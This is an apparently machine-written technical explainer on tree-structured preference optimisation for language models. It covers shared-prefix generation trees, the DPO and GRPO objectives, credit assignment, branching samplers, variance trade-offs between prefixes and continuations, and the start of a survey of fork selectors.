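# Tree-structured preference optimisation: training language models on many branches that share prefixes

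## Generation trees, preference pairs and group-relative training

Tree-structured preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a large language model on branching sets of its own outputs. The model writes several continuations of the same partial text, a grader scores the finished outputs, and the training step raises the probability of branches that scored well relative to those that scored badly. Most published experiments use tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems or questions the model answers using a search engine. The methods build on two older algorithms, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both can work without a tree, on complete outputs sampled separately. Adding a tree changes which pieces of text the training step compares.

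A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token according to these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, the model is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters.

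### One score for a long output

The reward usually arrives once, at the end, when the final answer is marked right or wrong or the program passes or fails its tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of working out which actions were responsible for that result. The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a solution to a grade-school problem at around 500 tokens and the average for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at about 23,000 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Agents that call tools over many turns can use even more. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens for a single reward.

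If training spreads the reward for the final outcome evenly across an attempt's steps, it treats good and bad steps alike. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) describes a failed attempt with one mistake among correct actions, where the update makes the correct actions less likely too. Training also discourages a good action when chance events in the environment make the attempt fail, and reinforces a bad action when they make it succeed.

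Uniform credit still gives a usable training signal, because a good step turns up in successful outputs more often than in failed ones, so with enough samples the errors tend to average out. Yang and colleagues make the corresponding point about REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, where using the whole return as the signal for each action gives an unbiased estimate with high variance. Coarse credit therefore mostly adds noise, and how much that matters depends on length. Zhang accepts that uniform credit works reasonably well for a single reasoning response, but estimates that at 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse. That figure comes from a scaling argument, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Uniform credit did improve a model in *TreeRL*, where Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary reinforcement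 learning on independent outputs and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score over six benchmarks from 36.0 to 41.6 per cent.

### What a comparison from the same prefix isolates

Suppose the sampler stops halfway through a solution and draws two continuations from there, and only one reaches the right answer. Both outputs share the same text before that point, so the difference in outcome must come from the continuations.

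According to Zhang, this reasoning requires the two branches to start from the same restored state and to share the policy that continues them, the length limit, the reward rule and the treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward between the paired branches is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of taking one action instead of the other. This effect depends on the set-up, because a stronger model continuing from the same point might recover from a step that would make a weaker one fail, and that would change the step's credit.

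Recorded outputs without a restored state can be much less informative, as a small counterexample from Zhang shows. A hidden coin decides whether the agent takes action A or action B, the visible text is always the same, and the reward is always one. This log is consistent with two cases. In one, B would always succeed and A succeeds only when the coin selects it. In the other, A and B are swapped. The average effect of choosing B over A is +1/2 in the first case and −1/2 in the second, so no estimator that uses only text, action and reward can recover even the sign.

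Restoring a saved prefix by feeding it back into the model does not exactly resume the original computation, because cached internal values and the sampler's state can differ. Zhang recommends running nominally identical branches several times to measure how much noise this adds. The difference is larger when an agent uses tools. If the agent has already edited a file or sent a message, re-reading the transcript does not undo it, so a fair comparison needs a checkpoint of the environment as well as the text.

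### The tree and its parts

A generation tree is a set of sampled outputs for one prompt, stored so that text common to several outputs appears only once. A fork is a position with two or more continuations, and the text from the prompt to that position is the shared prefix of every branch below it. Continuations that start at the same fork are sibling branches. A leaf is the end of one complete output, where the reward is assigned. A rollout is one complete output sampled during training, from prompt to leaf. The text between forks can be a few tokens, a reasoning step or, in agent training, a whole turn with a thought, an action and the resulting observation.

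The running example is a small tree. The prompt is a mathematics problem, and A and B are two ways to start solving it. The model finishes each one twice.

```
prompt ─┬─ A ─┬─ a1   reward 1
        │     └─ a2   reward 0
        └─ B ─┬─ b1   reward 0
              └─ b2   reward 0
```

The tree forks at the end of the prompt, after A and after B. The outputs a1 and a2 are siblings, but a1 and b1 are not, since they share only the prompt. Comparing a1 with a2 gives information about what happened after A, but not about whether A was a good start. That requires comparing A with B, each of which has two outcomes beneath it.

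Node values put this on a common scale. The value of a node is the expected final reward when the model continues from that prefix. Hou and colleagues estimate it as the share of correct leaves below the node:

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{|L(s)|}\sum_{l\in L(s)}\mathbf{1}(l\text{ is correct})$$

Here $s$ is the node, $L(s)$ is the set of leaves below it, $|L(s)|$ is the number of those leaves, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, A has value 0.5, B has value 0, and the root, which stands for the prompt alone, has value 0.25.

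These values are estimated from very few leaves. If A and B were equally good, each leading to a correct answer one time in four, a tree of this shape would still give them unequal values in about 54 per cent of cases. Sampling more continuations per prefix reduces this error. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a prefix's value as the mean reward of $M$ independent continuations, so the variance of the estimate is the variance of a single reward divided by $M$. For a prefix that succeeds half the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.35 with two continuations and 0.125 with sixteen.

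### The DPO loss

DPO learns from pairs. For one prompt there is a preferred output and a rejected one, and training widens the gap between their probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure that first fits a separate reward model to human judgements and then runs reinforcement learning against that model. Their loss rests on a log ratio $h_\theta$, which measures how much more probable an output is under the model in training than under a fixed reference model:

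$$h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred output is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The stored dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains $|\mathcal{D}|$ such triples. The model being trained assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the whole output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the same model from before this stage of training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

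Each term $\beta h_\theta(x,y)$ is an implicit reward, which grows as the model raises an output's probability relative to the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, if training raises the log probability of $y_w$ by 1 and lowers that of $y_l$ by 1, the margin becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to about 0.60. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order, and they report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

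When a1 is preferred and a2 rejected in the example tree, both outputs start with A, and the log probability of each is the log probability of A plus that of the text after A. The log probability of A cancels in the subtraction, so the loss depends only on the text after the fork. Treating the prompt plus A as the prompt and the two endings as the outputs gives the same loss. When a1 is paired with b1 instead, nothing cancels, and the loss favours A and its ending over B and its ending without indicating which part made a1 better.

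Preference pairs also leave some of the tree's information unused. The outputs a2, b1 and b2 all have reward 0, so their final rewards don't show which is better, although a2 continues a prefix that led to a correct answer half the time.

### The GRPO advantage

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method, and it needs no pairs. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a cheaper variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward at each token. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

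$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of outputs in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the advantage of the token at position $t$ in that output, meaning how much better than the baseline the update should treat it. The index $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, because every token of an output receives the same number. That number then enters a term $g_{i,t}$ for each token, and training maximises the average of these terms, less a penalty:

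$$g_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{t}(g_{i,t}-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}})}{|o_i|}\Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts and their sampled groups, the outer sum over the outputs in a group, and the inner sum over the tokens of one output. $o_i$ is output $i$, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability under the version of the model that sampled it. This ratio equals 1 at the first update after sampling, and the clip function removes the incentive to push it outside the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model, and here $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty.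 Some later systems omit the penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a mathematics model to use tools.

In the example the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| A, then a2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| B, then b1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
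| B, then b2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages depend on which standard deviation an implementation uses, so this is worth checking. The variance analysis by Wang and colleagues divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root, which makes the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. Zhang writes the GRPO advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. When all outputs in a group score the same, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator, so the advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

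The tokens of A receive +1.73 in one output and −0.58 in the other. If the outputs are equally long, the net push on A is positive and on B negative, which agrees with the node values. So ordinary GRPO does assign some credit to a first step when several outputs happen to contain it. But the formula uses only the four rewards, not where the outputs branched, so it doesn't distinguish an ending that tied with its sibling from one that lost. The text after B receives −0.58 in both b1 and b2, although the two tied and nothing in the tree suggests that either ending was worse. The ending of a2 receives the same −0.58, although it lost to a sibling with the same prefix.

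*DeepSeekMath* also explored a finer version, in which a second model scores every reasoning step and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. Trees are appealing in large part because they can supply step-level differences from the final rewards alone, without a model trained to score steps.

### Stored trees and fresh trees

There are two ways to train on trees. The first is to grow the trees once, store them, and apply a preference or ranking loss such as DPO to the stored branches. Training is then close to ordinary supervised learning, since the compute-heavy sampling happens beforehand, and the same data can be used for several runs. The drawback is that the trees reflect the behaviour of the model that grew them. As training changes the model, it may no longer produce the prefixes at which the stored branches split.

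The second route samples new trees from the current model at each training step and turns their rewards into advantages for a GRPO-style update. The data are on-policy, meaning that they are sampled from the model being trained, and the comparisons involve mistakes it still makes. However, every step requires fresh sampling and, in agent training, new tool calls.

Most of the 2024 work took the stored route. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, searched over reasoning steps and used DPO to train on the chosen step against its rejected siblings. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, replaced the pairs with a ranked list of branches. Tree search inside the training loop was rare, partly because classical search needs many sequential calls to build an output and so uses the hardware poorly. In 2025 Hou and colleagues avoided this problem for reasoning tasks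 by sampling whole outputs in parallel and then forking them, and Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for agents. Yang and colleagues still described search within the loop as largely open in 2026, but the number of methods has grown quickly. *SIPO* (2026) and *TreeHCA* (2026) each cite several that sample shared-prefix trees during training, and *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) combines advantages at three levels of the tree in a single update.

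## Growing the tree: sampling procedures and the number of branches

Most methods that grow new trees during training use the same basic procedure. The model generates several complete outputs, or chains, for a prompt. The training program picks positions in those chains as forks, feeds the text before each fork back into the model, and has the model generate new continuations that reach a final answer. The program can then pick further forks in the larger tree and repeat. The designer must still choose how much text separates one possible fork from the next, and how to divide a limited number of outputs between new prefixes and new continuations of old ones.

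### Complete chains first, forks second

Hou and colleagues describe their sampler, EPTree, with four numbers, written $(M, N, L, T)$:

1. Sample $M$ chains from the prompt in parallel. Each chain starts its own tree.
2. In each tree, choose the $N$ tokens at which the model was least certain, ignoring tokens near the end.
3. From each of those positions, sample $T$ new continuations and run them all to a final answer.
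4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 a total of $L$ times.

Each round adds $N \times T$ leaves to a tree that began with one, so the total number of leaves for a prompt is

$$M(TNL+1)$$

Hou and colleagues trained with $(6, 2, 1, 2)$. Each of the six trees has $2\times2\times1+1=5$ leaves, which makes 30 outputs per prompt.

$T$ counts only the new continuations. The original chain also carries on past the fork, so a fork with $T=2$ has three sibling branches. One of the six trees looks like this, with S1, S2 and S3 standing for consecutive pieces of the original chain:

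```
prompt ── S1 ─┬─ new ending 1
              ├─ new ending 2
              └─ S2 ─┬─ new ending 3
                     ├─ new ending 4
                     └─ S3 (original ending)
```

The value of S1 is estimated from five leaves, the value of S2 from three, and the value of each ending from only one. The five leaves below S1 give a less precise estimate than five independent continuations would, because three of them also share S2. In the worst case, S2 alone determines the reward of those three. The variance of the estimate for S1 is then 0.44 times the variance of a single reward, compared with 0.2 for five independent continuations. This makes the S1 estimate about as precise as one from 2.3 independent continuations.

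The tree grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $L$, because each round adds the same number of forks regardless of how many branches already exist. Splitting every branch in three at each of five levels would instead give $3^5 = 243$ leaves.

Other samplers have much the same design but are described in different notation. In all of them, the number of leaves is the number of initial chains plus the total number of forks times the number of new continuations per fork. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) tests trees with two forks per chain and two continuations per fork, so 2, 4 and 8 initial chains give 10, 20 and 40 leaves. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) starts from four chains and forks each one once into two new continuations, for 12 leaves. Chains that can't fork, because they have fewer than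 two tokens or have reached their length limit, are replaced with fresh chains from the prompt, so every prompt still has 12 outputs.

*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses more rounds with fewer forks in each. Its method, DART, trains a reasoning model to run Python code while it reasons. DART starts with two chains. In each of three rounds, it adds one fork anywhere in the tree and samples two continuations from it, which gives $2+3\times2=8$ leaves. At every fork, DART inserts a short hint that ends with the opening of a code block, so the model has to write code there.

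Before training, Hou and colleagues compared several tree shapes on 500 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. They measured PassRate, the percentage of problems for which at least one sampled output was correct. These are some of the shapes they tried:

| Shape $(M, N, L, T)$ | Leaves | PassRate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 independent chains | 16 | 52.4 | 19,858 |
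| (6, 2, 2, 1) | 30 | 54.4 | 20,537 |
| (6, 2, 1, 2) | 30 | 56.9 | 22,268 |
| (5, 1, 2, 3) | 35 | 58.6 | 21,895 |
| (7, 2, 1, 2) | 35 | 59.2 | 26,200 |

Every tree found more correct answers than the 16 chains but used somewhat more tokens. The ranking among the trees is less certain, since with 500 problems each percentage has a standard error of about two points. The shape $(5, 1, 2, 3)$ beat $(6, 2, 1, 2)$ with slightly fewer tokens, but it needs a second round of expansion. Hou and colleagues preferred $(6, 2, 1, 2)$, which needs only one.

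PassRate is a sensible measure of how well a sampler finds correct answers, but it is a poor guide to credit assignment because a tree can easily contain a correct answer and still yield a bad estimate of which prefix deserved credit for it.

### Why step-by-step search suits inference engines badly

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, builds its tree over many iterations. Each iteration starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at every node between branches that have scored well and branches rarely tried. It then adds a new step at the bottom, estimates that step's value (for example, by finishing the solution from there), and updates the average values along the path. The next iteration needs those updated averages, so the iterations have to run largely one after another.

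An inference engine, the software that runs a language model efficiently, works best when it generates many sequences at once. For each new token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve many sequences. Generating sixteen chains together therefore takes far less than sixteen times as long as generating one. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) loses much of this speedup because it sends the engine many short requests in sequence, with few to process together. Running several iterations at once uses more of the hardware's capacity, but each iteration then chooses its path using averages that don't yet include the others' results.

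A search that runs 100 iterations one after another needs at least 100 rounds of generation. EPTree with $L=1$ needs only two, one for the initial chains and one for all the new continuations, however many leaves the tree has.

At equal token budgets, Hou and colleagues found that MCTS and EPTree both produced about twice as many distinct answers as independent sampling, but MCTS had a lower PassRate than independent sampling. MCTS also loses parallelism, and EPTree loses some too, because its second round can't begin until there are finished chains to fork. Hou and colleagues put EPTree's speed at roughly half that of independent chains. Li and colleagues report that DART's repeated rounds also add delay, which they reduce by letting many requests run without waiting for one another.

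The second round needs no special search software. For each new continuation, the sampler in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* sends the engine an ordinary request that begins with the text before the fork. The engine reuses the internal values it already computed for that text and generates only the new part.

Forking during the first pass avoids the second round. In *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the sampler starts with one branch and extends it with the most probable token at each position. If another token is probable enough, and close enough in probability to the top one, the sampler starts a new branch with it. After a fixed number of tokens, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the new branch into its parent, and deletes the new branch if the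 two are too similar. Once it has enough branches, it continues them all by ordinary sampling.

This raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 65.9 to 70.9 per cent on Countdown, a number puzzle, and from 24.1 to 28.4 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The tree makes the outputs differ from one another, and the update remains ordinary GRPO. However, the early part of each output follows the most probable tokens, unlike the model's normal samples. Xing and colleagues therefore mix the tree outputs with ordinary samples and reduce the share of tree outputs as training goes on.

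### Tokens, segments, steps and turns

Samplers also differ in the unit of branching, the piece of text between one possible fork and the next. EPTree uses single tokens, so it can fork at almost any position. This gives the finest control, but many token choices don't affect the reasoning. Xing and colleagues give the example of "compute" and "calculate", whose continuations can easily end up on nearly the same path. Comparing such siblings gives little information about the step where they split.

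A sampler can instead cut the output into segments of a fixed length and fork only between them. *EPIG-Tree* describes an earlier method, TreePO, as modelling the tree at the segment level. Fixed lengths are easy to implement because the program doesn't have to recognise where a thought ends. The length still matters. Wang and colleagues tested TreeRPO on predicting the path of a robot arm through an image, and the error between the predicted and true paths was 157.0 with segments of up to 64 tokens and 165.3 with segments of up to 128. Ordinary GRPO had an error of 188.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two segment lengths to short responses, which can fit inside a single 128-token segment and leave no place to fork.

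Reasoning steps follow the meaning of the text more closely. Li and colleagues allow forks only at the end of a clause. Wang and colleagues use one boundary, the tag where the model finishes reasoning and starts its answer. On the robot-arm task this gave an error of 151.1, the lowest of the methods they compared. But TreeRPO differs from their method in ways other than its unit of branching, so the comparison doesn't show that the boundary caused the improvement.

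For agents, the natural unit for branching is a whole step, including the action and its result. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) runs one attempt to the end as a backbone. At selected steps, it takes a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the agent works. For each alternative, it restores the snapshot, samples a new action and runs the agent to the end. All siblings at a fork therefore start with the same files and program state, as well as the same text.

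Larger units leave fewer places to fork. A run of 64 turns has at most 64 places to fork between turns, even if it contains more than 100,000 tokens. Credit also becomes coarser, because everything inside a unit shares the same estimate. If a turn contains sensible reasoning followed by a mistaken argument in a tool call, both get the same credit. With any of these units, the sampler still needs a fork selector to choose among the possible positions.

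### More prefixes or more continuations

With a budget of 16 outputs, a sampler could generate 16 separate chains, or four prefixes with four continuations each. Wang and colleagues work out how this choice affects the noise in a prefix's advantage. They write $K$ for the number of prefixes and $M$ for the number of continuations per prefix. In $(M, N, L, T)$, by contrast, $M$ is the number of initial chains and $T$ is the number of new continuations.

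In their method, GRPO-MA (the letters stand for "multi-answer"), the prefix is the model's thought and the continuation is its answer. GRPO's formula then turns the estimated values $V(s_i)$ of the thoughts into advantages:

$$A(s_i)=\frac{V(s_i)-\bar V}{S_V}$$

Here $\bar V$ and $S_V$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $K$ values. The thought's tokens receive $A(s_i)$. The answer's tokens receive an advantage based on how the answer's reward compares with the rewards of all $K\times M$ answers for the prompt.

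Each $V(s_i)$ is the thought's true value $\mu_i$ plus some luck with variance $\sigma_i^2/M$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single reward after thought $i$. The harder part is following this luck through the division by $S_V$, which itself depends on all the values. Wang and colleagues use the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near the true values, and obtain

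$$\text{Var}[A(s_i)]\approx\frac{1}{M\sigma_\mu^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\delta_{ik}-\frac1K-\frac{\tilde\mu_i\tilde\mu_k}{K-1}\Big)^2\sigma_k^2$$

Here $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the variance of the true values of the $K$ thoughts, $\tilde\mu_i$ is how many standard deviations thought $i$ lies above their mean, and $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 when $k=i$ and 0 otherwise. The three terms in the bracket correspond to the three ways luck in $V(s_k)$ can affect $A(s_i)$: directly (when $k=i$), through the group mean, and through the group standard deviation.

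With more thoughts in the group, the mean and standard deviation settle down and their terms fade. The direct term stays, because the sampler still judges thought $i$ by the same $M$ answers. As $K$ grows without limit, the variance approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{M\sigma_\pi^2}$$

where $\sigma_\pi^2$ is the variance of true values over all the thoughts that the model might write for this prompt. Adding thoughts can't take the variance below this floor in the limit. Adding answers per thought shrinks the whole expression in proportion to $1/M$.

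For a numerical example, suppose half of the model's thoughts lead to a correct answer 70 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent of the time. The reward variance for any one thought is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, and the variance of the true values is $0.2^2=0.04$. For groups split evenly between the two kinds of thought, the formula gives these variances:

| Thoughts $K$ | Answers per thought $M$ | Outputs | Approximate variance of $A(s_i)$ |
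|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.97 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 4.31 |
| Very many | 1 | Very many | 5.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.49 |
| Very many | 4 | Very many | 1.31 |

With 16 outputs in total, sampling four thoughts with four answers each gives about a ninth of the variance of sampling 16 thoughts with one answer each. Going from four thoughts to 16 even raises the variance here. Wang and colleagues make the general point that adding thoughts to a finite group does not predictably reduce the variance.

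The formula is a first-order approximation and is rough when $M=1$. It divides by the spread of the true values, whereas the training program divides by the spread of the observed averages, which includes luck. With very many thoughts and one answer each, the observed standard deviation in this example is 0.5, so every advantage is either +1 or −1. The variance of a thought's advantage is then 0.84, while the formula gives 5.25. But the larger divisor also shrinks the signal, reducing the average advantage of a good thought from 1 to 0.4. By either calculation, the noise is about 2.3 times the signal, or about 1.15 times with four answers per thought. The floor therefore holds if we read it as noise relative to signal.

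This floor applies only to the noise in a single thought's advantage. The training update averages over all the thoughts in the group and over many prompts, so independent errors partly cancel and more thoughts still reduce its noise. The case for branching therefore depends heavily on compute. Extra answers are worthwhile when an answer takes much less compute to generate than a new thought, and less so when the answer makes up most of the output.

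The derivation also assumes that the $K$ prefixes are independent. GRPO-MA meets this condition because it samples every thought separately from the prompt. EPTree does not meet it. In the tree drawn earlier, for example, S2 continues S1, so their values share three leaves. Wang and colleagues fit TreeRL, TreePO and TreeRPO into the same formula only by treating those methods' prefixes as approximately independent.

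Even after a thought is finished, the reward can still depend on luck in the answer, which sampling several answers helps average out. Wang and colleagues fixed a thought and sampled four answers to it. On mathematics problems, the four answers did not all get the same reward in about 47 per cent of cases. This is less surprising given their prompt, which tells the model to plan in the thought and do all the calculations afterwards. On the robot-arm task, about a quarter of the answers had an advantage with the opposite sign to that of their thought. Ordinary GRPO samples only one answer per thought, so it would update many such thoughts in the wrong direction.

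### Four thoughts with four answers, or sixteen thoughts with one

The main experiments train Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Wang and colleagues use LoRA, a form of training that needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. The mathematics and programming runs each make one pass over 1,000 problems. GSM8K tests school-level mathematics, AIME 2024 tests competition-level mathematics, and HumanEval and LiveBench test programming. A gradient spike is a training step whose gradient is more than ten times the average for the run.

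| | 4 thoughts, 1 answer each | 16 thoughts, 1 answer each | 4 thoughts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 62.54 | 65.13 | 70.58 |
| AIME 2024, % correct | 2.07 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| Seconds per step, mathematics | 111 | 225 | 133 |
| Gradient spikes, mathematics | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| HumanEval, % correct | 56.10 | 57.80 | 58.66 |
| LiveBench, % correct | 6.59 | 6.30 | 6.73 |
| Seconds per step, programming | 76 | 187 | 93 |
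| Gradient spikes, programming | 6 | 25 | 10 |

The last two columns are the fair comparison because both use 16 outputs per prompt. Sampling four answers to each of four thoughts took 59 per cent as long per step as sampling 16 thoughts in mathematics, and half as long in programming. GSM8K accuracy was 5.5 points higher. The other three differences are below one point, and the tables give no spread over repeated runs, so they are best treated as ties. Most of the image tasks were also close. In object detection, for example, 69.71 per cent of predicted boxes passed the basic overlap test, compared with 69.03 per cent for 16 thoughts. The exception was the robot-arm task, where the error was 151.1, compared with 165.2 for 16 thoughts.

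The branched runs had fewer gradient spikes than the 16-thought runs in all seven text and image tasks, and avoided most of the instability that came with 16 thoughts. Compared with the smallest group, which had four thoughts with one answer each, branching had fewer spikes in four tasks, the same number in mathematics, and more in programming and in a task that involves finding an object to meet a stated need (6 against 5).

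Lower variance may not explain all of the gain over four single-answer thoughts. Sixteen outputs are also more likely to include a correct one, and a group with no correct outputs gives GRPO no accuracy signal. In mathematics, the share of prompts with at least one correct output rose from 19 per cent with four outputs to 35 per cent with four answers to each of four thoughts. With 16 separate thoughts the share was higher, at 43 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K was lower, so the share can't fully explain the difference in accuracy.

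A robot-manipulation test is harder to interpret. Success on familiar kinds of object rose from 10.75 to 31.40 per cent when each of four thoughts had four answers instead of one. Wang and colleagues report no run with 16 thoughts on this task, so some or all of the gain might come from having four times as many outputs.

They also tried to reduce the luck in answers by sampling them at a lower temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. With one answer per thought, this cut the robot-arm error from 188.0 to 178.6, still well above 151.1. It also changes what the training measures, because a thought's value becomes its expected reward when answers are sampled at the lower temperature. Raising the number of answers per thought from one to eight reduced most of the error measures on this task, with smaller gains at each step, as expected from a $1/M$ term. Four thoughts with three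 answers each beat 16 thoughts with one answer each, using 12 outputs instead of 16.

With a newer text-only model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the three set-ups scored 17.53, 17.90 and 18.07 per cent in mathematics, in the order of the table. The differences are tiny, but each step of the branched run took only 55 per cent as long as a step of the run with 16 thoughts. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wang and colleagues claim the same accuracy at roughly half the compute, which the evidence supports better than a general gain in accuracy. That evidence comes mostly from LoRA training of a small model with a single fork point per output. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved on the robot-arm task, but the tests did not cover much larger models or trees with many nested forks.

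### A larger tree with the same number of trained outputs

Enlarging a tree usually means that credit estimates are based on more leaves and that more outputs enter the training update. Li and colleagues separated these two effects in a test with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. They enlarged DART's tree from 8 leaves to 15 by using three initial chains, four rounds and three continuations per fork. They computed credit from all 15 leaves, then drew 8 at random for training, the same number as before.

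| Benchmark | One attempt, 8 leaves | One attempt, 15 leaves | Eight attempts, 8 leaves | Eight attempts, 15 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.47 | 73.61 | 91.37 | 91.73 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.56 | 66.81 | 85.76 | 87.02 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.65 | 66.24 | 83.75 | 83.98 |

The first two columns of figures give the percentage of questions the model answers correctly in one attempt, and the last two give the percentage it answers correctly at least once in eight attempts. With eight attempts, the larger tree does better on all three benchmarks, but with one attempt its accuracy is slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe it as better on all three. The largest gain is 1.26 points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and there are no error bars.

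A small effect is unsurprising, because going from two continuations per fork to three reduces the standard error of a branch's estimated value by only about 18 per cent. The test therefore gives weak support for growing a larger tree purely to improve the estimates, and it doesn't show what four or eight times as many continuations would do. A tree can also be too small, since Ji and colleagues saw training collapse when they compared branches only within trees that had too few of them.

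When Hou and colleagues trained on 16 outputs instead of all 30 from their trees, the average score over six benchmarks fell by 3.2 points. Changing the number of outputs in the update had a larger effect than the change tested in DART, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A training run that generates 30 leaves and discards half of them may lose much of the benefit of generating them.

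## Choosing where to fork

Generating continuations takes so much compute that most samplers fork each chain only once or twice, even when the chain runs to thousands of tokens. The fork selector is the rule that picks where to fork. Forking at a bad position takes as much compute as forking at a good one but gives much less training signal.

### Open outcomes and turning points

Siblings are informative when they receive different rewards. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, comparing them gives no signal about the text after the fork, although their rewards still count in comparisons with the rest of the tree. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* describes the target using a value curve, $V^*(t)$, which gives the node value (here the chance of a correct answer) at every position $t$ in a chain. When $k$ siblings continue independently from a position with value $V^*$, the chance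 that they all receive the same reward is

$$(V^*)^k+(1-V^*)^k$$

For three siblings, this chance is 25 per cent at a value of 0.5, 73 per cent at 0.9 and 94 per cent at 0.98.

The best place to fork is where the outcome is still open and the next step is about to settle it. Suppose the value stays at 0.5 for 2,000 tokens and then one step decides the result. Sibling branches that fork at the start of this stretch will often receive different rewards, but the update will spread the credit over 2,000 tokens that made no difference. Forking just before the decisive step produces the same difference in rewards and puts the credit much closer to its cause.

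Measuring the value curve directly would take many continuations from every position, so selectors use cheaper signals:

| Selector | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fixed grid | Number of tokens | Nothing |
| Delimiter | Line breaks or punctuation | Nothing |
| Surprisal | How improbable the sampled token was | Token probabilities |
| Entropy | Spread of the next-token distribution | Token probabilities |
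| Entropy after a tool call | Rise in entropy once the result arrives | Token probabilities |
| Attention | Influence of a step on later tokens | Attention weights |
| Information gain | Change in the probability of the reference answer | The reference answer and a scoring pass |
| Belief shift | Change in the model's own answer | A short probe, or access to the model's layers |
| Gradient information | Differences in value between possible actions | Trial continuations |

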